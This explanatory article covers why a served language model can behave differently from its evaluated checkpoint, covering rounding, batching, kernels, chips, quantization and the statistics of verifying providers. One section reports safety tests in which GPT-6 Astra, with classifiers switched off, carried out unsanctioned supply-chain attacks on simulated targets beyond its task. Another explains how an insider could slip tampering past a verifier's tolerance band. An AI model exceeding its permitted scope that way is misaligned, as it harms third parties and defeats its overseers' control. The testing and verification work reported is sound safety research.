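# Why a served AI model can behave differently from the one that was evaluated, without tampering

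## What is evaluated, what is served, and what lies between them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developer trains it, saves the result, and tests it for skill and dangerous behavior before release. Users then send requests to a data center, where the developer or another company runs the model on specialized chips and sends back answers. The model rarely runs the same way in service as it did in testing. The chips, software, numerical rounding, instructions and safety filters can all differ, and any of these differences can change the answers even if nobody has tampered with the model.

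The *checkpoint* is the saved file of model weights (the billions of numbers set during training) that people reviewed and evaluated. The *served configuration* is everything that produces the answers users get: weights, numerical precision, software, chips, sampling settings and prompts. Evaluators also need a configuration to run the checkpoint, so a test result always describes the checkpoint and their setup together.

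### From checkpoint to answer

An operator first copies the weights into the memory of its chips, and often alters them while doing so. *Quantization*, for example, stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits. This rounds the weights and lets a large model fit on fewer chips. The served weights may therefore differ from the evaluated ones before the first request arrives.

A request then passes through the *harness*, the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools, memory and settings. The harness puts the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words. A load balancer sends the assembled text to one of many servers, which can differ from one another. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company runs its Claude models on three families of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), each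 of which needs its own optimizations.

On the server, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *forward pass* runs them through the model's layers, which mostly multiply numbers by the weights and add up the products. It produces the *logits*, a score for every possible next token before one is chosen.

The forward pass runs as a series of *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one mathematical operation on a chip. Chips keep a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of the additions affects the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Another kernel or another type of chip may add in a different order. The same kernel on the same chip may also vary its order because of *batching*, the processing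 of several users' requests together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking whether a provider has run a model as promised, explains that the order often depends on the size of the batch, which rises and falls with the load on the server.

Other people's requests can affect the output more directly in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called "experts". Each expert can process only a limited number of tokens per batch, so which experts a token reaches can depend on what else is in the batch.

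*Sampling* is the choice of the next token from the model's scores, or logits. Its main setting is the temperature, T. A token with logit ℓᵢ gets a probability proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/T), so a low temperature favors the highest-scoring tokens. Two other settings limit which tokens can be chosen. Top-k keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, which Anthropic typically sets at 0.99 or 0.999. Most modern serving software then draws a random number zᵢ for each remaining token and picks the token with the largest ℓᵢ + T·zᵢ. Two runs that use the same random seed draw the same zᵢ, so if their settings also match, they can pick different tokens only if their logits differ.

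Such differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, representable numbers near 12.5 are 0.0625 apart. Suppose the temperature is zero and the two best candidates have logits of 12.5 and 12.4375. If rounding lowers the first by one step and raises the second by one step, their order reverses. The server adds the chosen token to the text and runs the next forward pass, reusing stored intermediate results for earlier tokens (the *KV cache*, which operators can also quantize). Every later prediction depends on the changed text, so two answers that first differ at a single word may end with different conclusions.

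Prompts are set before any of this arithmetic takes place and can affect behavior far more. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for its flagship model, describes a test in realistic workplace applications such as email and sales software. Each model was run with and without a "confirmation policy", which tells it when to stop and ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, produced a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. For unauthorized transactions alone, Sol's rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Users get the policy by default, so treating the results without it as a description of the service would overstate Sol's rate of misbehavior by more than a factor of two and Astra's only slightly.

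### Four kinds of difference

Numerical noise is the rounding just described. It occurs in software that works as intended, and when adding numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum, there is no reason to treat either sum as the correct one.

A fault is a mistake in the software or its setup that makes it do something its makers did not intend. Faults can occur in evaluation as easily as in serving. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, nineteen days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

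Operators also make deliberate changes, such as quantizing a model to save money, rewriting a system prompt, adding a safety filter or replacing the checkpoint with a newer one under the same name. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may not match the values published at launch. Only some operators disclose such changes.

Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorized change to the weights or the served configuration. By contrast, *drift* here means a difference between evaluated and served behavior that nobody introduced to subvert the model. It includes noise, faults and authorized changes made to save resources.

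The same symptom can come from noise, a fault, undisclosed cost-cutting or tampering, which makes the cause hard to identify from outside. If a coding assistant begins to produce programs with syntax errors, rounding may have tipped a close choice between two tokens, or a fault may be corrupting the output, as one of Anthropic's three serving bugs of August and September 2025 did. The host may also have quantized the model too aggressively, or an insider may have edited the sampling code to spoil one customer's work. Anthropic evidently expected its users to suspect cost-cutting, since it flatly denies in its account of the bugs that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. A user with a broken program cannot check that. More answers would help to separate noise from the other causes, because noise should not push consistently in one direction. They would not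 separate undisclosed cost-cutting from tampering, since the two can consist of the same change to the same file and differ only in whether someone with the authority to approve it did so.

### A test with the classifiers switched off

Some differences between the tested and the served model are deliberate. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. AISI had given a pre-release Astra difficult hacking exercises and checked whether the model would attack targets outside them, in particular by slipping malicious code into open-source software that other people install. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, separate safeguards designed to block this kind of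 activity, to measure what the model attempts when nothing blocks it.

Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The wording of the task mattered a great deal. In the runs that OpenAI's system card reports, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. (The first of these rates, 12%, is well below 29.2%, so the two documents presumably count different runs or different acts.)

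The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of protection: the model's own trained refusals, classifiers around it, and later detection of abuse. At launch, OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. The 29.2% figure is therefore evidence about what Astra will try, but a poor estimate of how often the public version would carry out an attack. An evaluator who left the classifiers on would have learned about them, but little about what happens if they fail or someone removes them.

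The same issue came up again in December 2026. AISI tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, against a simulated company network, again with safeguards disabled, and both models broke in on every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released one has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

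Even the public version of a model can vary by account. OpenAI applies a more conservative refusal boundary to accounts it considers risky. It also offers vetted security firms GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, under the name Daybreak Blue, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The size of such a difference is hard to guess from its description. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Sol completed only 2.0% of advanced cyber requests with Daybreak Blue access, compared with 1.5% with the guardrails in place, so most of the refusals evidently come from the model itself.

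### The verifier's problem

This is more than a matter of quality control, because an insider, meaning someone with legitimate access to the systems, may have a motive to interfere. An engineer who maintains the serving software could make a model favor one company's products or write code with weak security for a chosen customer, and would know which checks the change has to pass.

The checkpoint is the easiest part to protect. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them. A developer can also record a *cryptographic hash* of the file, which is a short, fixed-length string computed from the file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different file that matches it. Changing a single bit gives an entirely different hash, so a hash is an excellent test of whether two files are *bit-exact*, or identical in every bit, but useless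 for telling whether they are nearly the same. A quantized copy of an untouched checkpoint fails the test. A match on a stored file also does not prove that this file produced the answer a user received.

So a verifier has to examine the answers, and comparing them exactly usually fails. Exact comparison works where the model, software and type of chip stay fixed and the kernels have *batch invariance*, meaning that a request gives bit-identical results whatever else is in its batch. The verifier can then rerun the request and check that the answers are identical. But real services mix chips and software, and Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will still have to tolerate some harmless variation. Verifiers usually compare the answers with those of a *reference implementation*, a trusted copy of the model and its software, and accept any difference within a *tolerance band*, which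 they set from runs known to be honest.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a verifier that must decide between two hypotheses about a provider, the party that runs the model. Either the provider followed the specification and any discrepancy is harmless numerical noise, or it deviated, for instance by using the wrong weights, an undeclared quantization or a different temperature. The specification fixes the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the random seed. The verifier scores how far a batch of answers departs from the reference and flags the batch if the score exceeds a threshold.

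A verifier can raise an alarm about a provider that followed the specification (a *false positive*) or pass a deviation (a *false negative*). For a given test and amount of evidence, reducing one error rate increases the other. A verifier that checks 2,000 batches a day and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would raise about 20 false alarms a day, or over 7,000 a year. Engineers who have traced several hundred alarms to rounding will stop investigating, so they will miss a real attack even if the verifier flags it. To get down to one false alarm a year, the verifier needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 730,000. If it reaches that rate by widening the tolerance band, it also gives an insider more room to make changes undetected. The insider can keep every change small, or make a large change on only a few chosen prompts so that it hardly moves a score averaged over many tokens.

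The two hypotheses also do not correspond one to one with the four kinds of difference. Noise and any setting included in the specification fall under the first. Faults, undeclared economies and tampering all fall under the second, so after a correct alarm the verifier still has to find out which of them caused it. Some tampering may raise no alarm, because the test takes the prompt as given and checks whether the provider computed the answer to it properly. If an insider adds a line to the system prompt and the log records that line, the reference implementation receives the same altered prompt and reproduces the altered answer.

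## One prompt run a thousand times: batching, kernels and hardware

Numerical noise alone can make a model give dozens of different answers to one prompt. In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. He set the temperature to zero, so the server always chose the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random, and each answer ran to 1,000 tokens. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

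All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are correct. Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct answers, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later on. When Horace He repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

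### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores a floating-point number as a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Two sums from He's post show what the limit does:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the 64-bit format that He used here, representable numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ therefore gives 10²⁰ again, and the subtraction leaves nothing. In the second sum the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 survives. Mathematicians call ordinary addition associative because (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). Floating-point addition is *non-associative*: the grouping can change the result. (Swapping two numbers is harmless, since a + b still equals b + a.)

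He also took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero and summed them in 10,000 random orders. He got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. A language model does sums like this constantly, because every entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of products, often thousands. It also usually works in bf16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

Rounding explains why adding numbers in a different order gives a different result, but not why the order would change between two runs of the same prompt. The usual explanation was concurrency. A GPU runs many threads at once, and if each adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an "atomic add"), the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. Simon Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, writes that he, like many others, had believed this.

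He rejects this account because a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. Programmers can usually give each processor core a complete sum, or split a sum into fixed pieces and combine them in a fixed order, with very little loss of speed. As a check, he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. The results were identical in every bit, although the GPU was using floating-point numbers and many threads.

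But when he ran the multiplication for one row of a matrix alone, and then for that row together with 2,047 others, the results for that row differed. Each calculation gives the same result when repeated, so the difference came only from the batch size. A server that receives the same requests in the same batches will give exactly the same answers, but a user cannot arrange that because the batches depend on other users' requests.

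### From server load to a changed word

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how this happens. A kernel must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for one user's request on a chip with two cores.

1. The load on the server changes. Modern serving software admits new requests and removes finished ones between one token and the next, so the batch can change size many times during a single answer.
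2. The kernel adapts to the batch. If the request is alone, the kernel splits its four numbers between the two cores so that neither is idle. If there are four requests, each core can take two whole requests and there is no need to split any of them.
3. The order of addition changes with it. The request gets (a + b) + (c + d) when it is alone and ((a + b) + c) + d when it has company. With a = 100, the other three at 0.4 and three significant digits, the first order gives 101 and the second gives 100.
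4. The difference passes through the remaining layers and shifts the logits slightly.
5. If the two best tokens are close enough, they change places, and the rest of the answer follows from a different word.

Rounding can change which token ranks first only when the top two are nearly tied. If it moves each logit by at most ε, the top two tokens can change places only if the gap between their logits is no more than 2ε. In most positions in a text, the top token leads by more than that, so rounding has no visible effect.

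### How often a token flips

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, May 2026) measured how often the last step happens. It tested five open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on competition mathematics (MATH500), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and Python programming (HumanEval). Each request ran in batches of several sizes, in bf16 and at temperature zero. The paper compared each output, token by token, with a reference run of the same request on batch-invariant kernels.

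A "flip" is a position where the two runs choose different tokens. Chu and colleagues counted positions only up to the first flip, since after it the two runs are continuing different texts and will disagree for that reason alone. These are the shares of counted positions that flipped:

| Model | GSM8K (arithmetic) | HumanEval (programming) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.45% | 0.59% | 0.36% |
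| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32% | 0.51% | 0.48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86% | 1.27% | 0.67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61% | 0.84% | 0.47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.02% | 1.09% | 1.16% |

The batches in this test held copies of a single prompt, unlike real traffic. With mixed prompts, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 was about the same, at 0.53%.

Even rates this low change most long answers. If each token has a 0.5% chance of flipping and the chances are independent, a 500-token answer stays unchanged with probability 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%. That probability is about 20% at the lowest rate in the table and about 0.2% at the highest.

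But flips are clearly not independent. If they were, a rate of 0.5% per token would let only about 60% of runs get through 102 tokens without a flip, yet all 1,000 of He's runs, which used a different model, did. Flips are concentrated at points where the top candidate tokens are almost equally likely, and some texts have more of these points than others. Suppose half of all answers carry no risk and the other half carry 1% per token. The average is still 0.5%, but slightly more than half of the 500-token answers would stay unchanged. The 8% figure therefore shows how small risks add up, but it is a poor forecast for any particular prompt.

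The evidence for near ties is good for four of the five models. In 94% to 99% of their flips, the token from the reference run was among the top two candidates in the batched run, and it was always among the top three. In the distilled DeepSeek model, however, about 10% of flips involved a token outside the top 50, which a near tie between two candidates cannot explain.

Chu and colleagues also checked whether differences build up before the first flip. They compared the KV cache of each batched run with that of its reference. The gap was small and steady until the flip, when it jumped (41-fold for one part of the cache in Llama-3.1-8B). Two very different answers may therefore come from computations that were almost identical until a single word changed.

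Hardware and batch size can affect test scores too. In a 2025 study summarized in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), Yuan and colleagues ran the same models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, varied by up to 9%, or about three problems, and the length of answers varied by up to 9,000 tokens. An evaluator who runs such a test once could easily mistake this variation for a real difference between two versions of a model.

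### Keeping the order fixed

To make a kernel batch-invariant, a programmer has to fix the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. Making a whole forward pass batch-invariant requires three such kernels, one for each operation that adds up many numbers.

*Normalization* divides each token's numbers by their typical size, which requires summing their squares. He's kernel always computes each token's whole sum on one core, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle.

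*Matrix multiplication* is harder to keep consistent across batch sizes. Standard libraries divide the result into tiles and give each tile to a core. If there are too few tiles to occupy every core, they split individual sums among several cores, or use a different chip instruction that suits smaller tiles and may add the numbers in a different order. Horace He compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

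*Attention* is the operation through which each token draws on the tokens before it. Its result can depend on whether the server processes a prompt all at once or in chunks, with earlier chunks stored in the KV cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. It needs five blocks for 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones (three plus two), but only four for 128 tokens processed together, so it adds the numbers in different groups. Horace He's solution is to write the new tokens into the cache first and then treat all the tokens alike.

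The second complication is that attention over a long text is slow unless several cores share the work. Ordinary kernels divide the text evenly into as many pieces as it takes to keep the chip busy, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. He fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

### What deterministic serving costs

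He generated 1,000 short answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with his first deterministic version and 42 seconds after he improved the attention kernel.

Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, soon added similar modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% with SGLang's mode and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The mode did not support mixture-of-experts models at the time, but SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes an example with one. The mode also works at temperatures above zero if the requests use the same random seed. Operators still have to switch it on.

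The vLLM mode is also optional, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as a beta feature. An earlier version of the document said the mode required Nvidia's H-series or B-series chips, while the current one also lists older Nvidia chips and some from AMD and Intel. The list of tested models now includes large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b.

The slowdown can be much larger on big models. Zhao and colleagues timed one decoding step, which produces the next token for every request in a batch, on Qwen3-235B with 32 requests. The step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. Across their tests, batch invariance cut the number of tokens served per second by up to 74%.

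One customer who wants reproducible answers can also slow down everyone else. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. Because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, output fell by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why operators mostly keep deterministic modes for debugging and verification. A verifier should not assume that a commercial service uses one unless the provider has committed to it.

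Researchers have found faster methods. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch as long as the batch size stays the same, so CoRun processes each prompt alone and then pads every decoding step to a fixed size with dummy requests. A step then takes 32.6 milliseconds. LLM-42 keeps the fast kernels, recomputes the tokens deterministically and corrects any that differ. MarginGate does this recomputation only when the top two logits are close.

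On Llama-3.1-8B, MarginGate checked 18.6% of steps and made every tested answer match its reference. This added 29% to the running time, compared with 65% for checking every token. On the distilled DeepSeek model, it had to check half the steps, and the prototype, which restarts generation after each correction, was slower than checking every token.

Whether the production modes work as promised depends on the model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested recent versions of vLLM and SGLang in September 2026. It varied the batch, how the prompt was split into chunks and whether cached text was reused, and compared tokens generated one at a time with the same tokens processed together. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced bit-identical logits in all 784 comparisons. SGLang did the same with one of its attention kernels. With another, its logits matched in only 3 of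 the 384 comparisons between generated and jointly processed tokens. This mismatch matters to a verifier who wants to check a finished answer in one pass, because the provider generated it token by token.

With Gemma3-4B, both programs failed some comparisons in every category. One vLLM configuration matched in 193 of 296 batch comparisons and in none of the 90 comparisons that changed the chunks. Qin and colleagues point out that such mismatches are not necessarily bugs, and Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models. But an honest provider could turn on batch invariance for this model and still fail a bit-exact check. Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, passed every comparison on seven models. They designed it around a formal definition of determinism and used software tools to prove that it meets that definition under certain assumptions about the compiler and hardware.

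### Other chips, more chips and experts

All of these guarantees apply to a single type of chip. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the order of addition on the chip it runs on, but another chip may use a different order. Standard libraries pick different kernels for different generations of GPU. The arithmetic itself also differs, so two chips can run the same kernel on the same numbers and return different bits. Most matrix multiplication on Nvidia GPUs runs on tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia does not document how these round intermediate sums, and Cooper and colleagues cite several studies that found differences between generations.

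Cooper and colleagues tested seven matrix multiplications on three Nvidia chips, the A100, L40S and H100. They used LayerCast, an existing method that reduces noise by computing in 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The A100 and L40S produced different bits for all seven, and in each mismatch 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed. The differences were at most about five millionths of the scale of the output, so LayerCast's answers usually have the same words even though the underlying numbers differ.

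Even two chips of the same type can end up with different kernels. Some software uses *autotuning*, which times several versions of a kernel on the machine and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search for nine matrix sizes, and it chose the same version on all three chips for only three of them. When they repeated the search on a single chip, the choice changed for one size because two versions were almost equally fast. An operator who retunes a server after a restart could change the low-order bits of its results without changing anything else.

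Their own system, ReproFuse, uses no autotuning and avoids tensor cores. It uses simpler instructions whose results follow a public standard, and it chooses the order of addition based only on the size of the matrices. All seven multiplications then gave identical bits on the three chips. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but it covers only the model's linear layers (its large matrix multiplications), so attention and the remaining operations could still differ between chips. It also covers only Nvidia hardware, so a company like Anthropic, which uses three families of chips, would have a harder task.

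The same experiments produced a false alarm because the standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, so runs on either side of midnight received different prompts. In tests that ran over two calendar days, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to diverge between GPUs for this reason alone, and would not have diverged otherwise. Cooper and colleagues had to hold the date constant before they could measure the hardware's effect. A verifier who compares answers without comparing the complete prompts could make the same mistake.

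Large models also need several chips at once. In *tensor parallelism*, each chip holds a slice of a weight matrix and computes part of every sum, and the chips then add their parts together. The order of addition matters with four or more chips, but not with two, because swapping the terms of a single addition makes no difference. The current vLLM mode always adds the parts in the same order. That makes the answers repeatable on four chips, but a server that spreads the model over eight divides each sum into different parts, so its answers can differ. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in the number of chips from CoRun's guarantee, along with changes of hardware, kernel version and numerical format. To match the provider's output bit for bit, a reference implementation would have to copy the provider's arrangement in all these respects.

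Mixture-of-experts models can also amplify small numerical differences when they choose which experts process each token. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes how OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b makes this choice. In each of its 24 layers, a router scores 32 experts for every token, sends the token to the four with the highest scores, and mixes their outputs according to those scores. *ProbMoE* (2026) explains that small changes in the scores leave the selection the same until two scores cross, when it changes abruptly. If rounding swaps the fourth- and fifth-ranked experts, the token passes through a different set of weights.

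The fourth expert has the smallest share in the mixture, which limits the damage. But the model makes this choice 24 times per token, and each choice could be a near tie. In a separate experiment, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found standard routing "brittle" because small, meaningless noise changed which experts were selected. MarginGate measured its flip rates on dense models, which have no router, so those rates may well understate the rates for mixture-of-experts models.

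Competition for places with popular experts evidently did not affect the answers in He's experiment, because batch-invariant kernels were enough to make all 1,000 identical. It could have in principle, since the model He used, Qwen3-235B, is also a mixture-of-experts model.

### Defective chips

Some numerical differences come from broken hardware. *Silent data corruption* occurs when a faulty chip returns a wrong result without any sign of an error, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). The best recent evidence comes from training. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that handled 40 such incidents at ByteDance. The faults often appeared as chips aged, and they depended on the data, so a chip could pass general stress tests and then fail on particular inputs. The error-correcting codes that protect a chip's memory did not catch the errors because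 they arose in the chip's logic. Engineers had to replay the exact workload that had triggered a failure to find the defective chip.

A verifier would have trouble telling this kind of fault in a serving chip from tampering, because an insider could also alter a machine to go wrong only on certain inputs. Deterministic serving would make the fault easier to investigate. Two healthy chips of the same type, running the same batch-invariant software on the same request, should give bit-identical results, so an engineer could repeat the request on a second machine and treat any difference as a defect or a change in the setup. With ordinary kernels, the engineer would first have to rule out the effect of other requests in the batch.

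## How quantization changes what a model does

Operators also round a model's numbers on purpose. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes in bf16, too much for a single 80-gigabyte GPU, but only about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Using fewer bits per weight also speeds up answers, because a chip that generates one token at a time spends much of its time reading weights from memory. This rounding is far coarser than the noise from batching or a change of chip. It also stays the same from one request to the next, so it can shift a model's behavior consistently in one direction.

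### Rounding a block of weights

Quantization software divides the weights into blocks and gives each block its own step size. Take a block whose largest weight is 0.70, and integer codes from −7 to 7, which fit into 4 bits. The step is the largest weight divided by the largest code:

step = 0.70 / 7 = 0.10

The software divides each weight by the step, rounds the result to the nearest integer and stores it. To use the weight, the chip multiplies the integer by the step. With this block's step of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 3.4, which rounds to 3 and is restored as 0.30. A weight of −0.12 is restored as −0.10, and 0.04 becomes zero. No weight in this block can be off by more than half a step, or 0.05.

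One unusually large weight can make the rest of its block less accurate. If the largest weight were 7.0, the step would be 1.0 and the other three weights would become zero. Software therefore keeps the blocks short, often 32, 64 or 128 weights. Each block must also store its step size, which takes space. If 64 weights share a 16-bit step and a 16-bit offset, that adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" file of this kind uses 4.5 bits per weight.

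This simple method is called round-to-nearest. Two popular alternatives, GPTQ and AWQ, first run sample text through the model. GPTQ then adjusts some weights to offset the rounding errors in others, while AWQ reduces the rounding error in the weights that matter most to the output. Two operators can therefore start from the same checkpoint, both choose 4 bits, and end up with different weights.

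The formats differ in how they space their values. INT8 and INT4 use evenly spaced integers, as in the example. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format with finer steps near zero. NF4 has 16 levels, spaced most closely near zero, where most weights are. MXFP4 and NVFP4 are 4-bit floating-point formats in which each short block of values shares a scale.

Operators can quantize the activations and the KV cache as well as the weights. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each token, and rounding them lets the chip do its multiplications in a lower-precision format. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) explains that activations are harder to round well because a few can be up to 100 times larger than the average. Operators have more reason to quantize the KV cache when conversations are long. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns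 that a label such as "FP8" can refer to weights rounded when the model is loaded, to the KV cache or to the multiplications themselves, and that these are not interchangeable.

### What happens to test scores

Early results on well-tuned quantization were reassuring. Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. On one set of standard tests, the smallest model (8 billion parameters) averaged 74.06 in bf16, 73.55 in FP8 and 73.11 with 4-bit weights. The largest (405 billion parameters) averaged 86.79, 86.89 and 86.78 in the same three formats.

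Most of those tests use short questions. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) used much longer texts in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* They ran five models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion), each in bf16 and in five quantized versions, at temperature zero on about 9,700 test examples. In some tasks, the model had to find a fact hidden in a text of up to 128,000 tokens, in English or one of 25 other languages. In others, it had to check claims about whole novels, write biographies, or write stories that met a list of constraints.

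The two 8-bit versions (FP8 and GPTQ) lost less than one percentage point on average. With 4-bit weights, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ 2.7, and NF4, as implemented in the bitsandbytes library, 6.9. The losses grew with the length of the text.

Results differed greatly between the models behind these averages. On the multilingual retrieval test, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points with NF4, while the similarly sized Qwen-2.5-72B gained 0.6. Across all tasks, the Llama model lost 32 points. If the averages give the five models equal weight, it accounts for 6.4 of the 6.9 points lost with NF4. An operator who read only the average would expect a moderate loss from NF4 on every model, but a small loss or a severe one is more likely.

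The same caution applies to the results by language. With 4-bit weights, the models lost between 2.1 and 4.6 points in English, depending on the method. With NF4, they lost 14 points in other widely used languages and 8.4 in four languages with small Wikipedias (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil). A 59-point loss in one of the five models would lower the average by almost 12 points, so much of the NF4 loss probably comes from Llama-3.1-70B. But the models also lost 4.7 points in those four languages with AWQ, and Mekala and colleagues found the losses outside English statistically significant.

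Gentler quantization can leave performance in other languages almost unchanged. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares FP8 and bf16 versions of a model built for Indian languages on 32 benchmarks. The average difference in score was 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The FP8 version scored higher on 17 benchmarks and lower on 15, though it was slightly worse at translation and summarization in Indian languages.

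Quantizing a model to fewer bits does not always degrade it more. In *OWL* (2025), a study of how well models recognize passages from books, Llama-3.1-70B lost up to 25 points on translated passages with 8-bit weights but often matched the original model with 4-bit weights. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 76 quantized configurations and also concluded that the number of bits alone does not determine the damage.

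The damage from quantization also depends on how difficult the task is. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models that reason at length before they answer. With the best methods, 8-bit weights and activations barely reduced accuracy and 4-bit weights reduced it by about one point, but 3-bit weights were risky. Accuracy fell up to four times as much on hard competition mathematics as on school arithmetic. A developer who checks a quantized model only on easy questions may therefore miss most of the damage.

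The FP8 models in Mekala's comparison needed newer H100 chips, while all the others ran on A100s, so the change of chip may account for part of the small FP8 differences.

### The same score from different answers

A quantized model can get the same score as the original while giving different answers. If quantization turns 50 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones, the score stays the same. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call such changes *flips* and count them as a share of all questions. (These differ from the token flips in the previous section, where a single word changed.) They found that quantized models often scored within 2 points of the original while 5% or more of their answers had flipped.

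Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel because rounding changes wrong answers more easily. A model tends to score its right answers well above the alternatives and its wrong answers only slightly above them. Quantizing Llama-2-70B with one 4-bit method, for example, changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Without this difference, more answers would probably flip from right to wrong, because a model usually starts with more right answers than wrong ones, and a right answer on a four-choice question has three ways to go wrong.

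Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly before quantization. After quantization, it gets 30 of those 600 wrong and gives a different answer to 53 of the 400 it had gotten wrong. If it chose those 53 new answers at random from the three remaining options, about 18 would be correct. In practice more are correct, because the remaining options are not equally likely, so the number of correct answers gained is close to the 30 lost.

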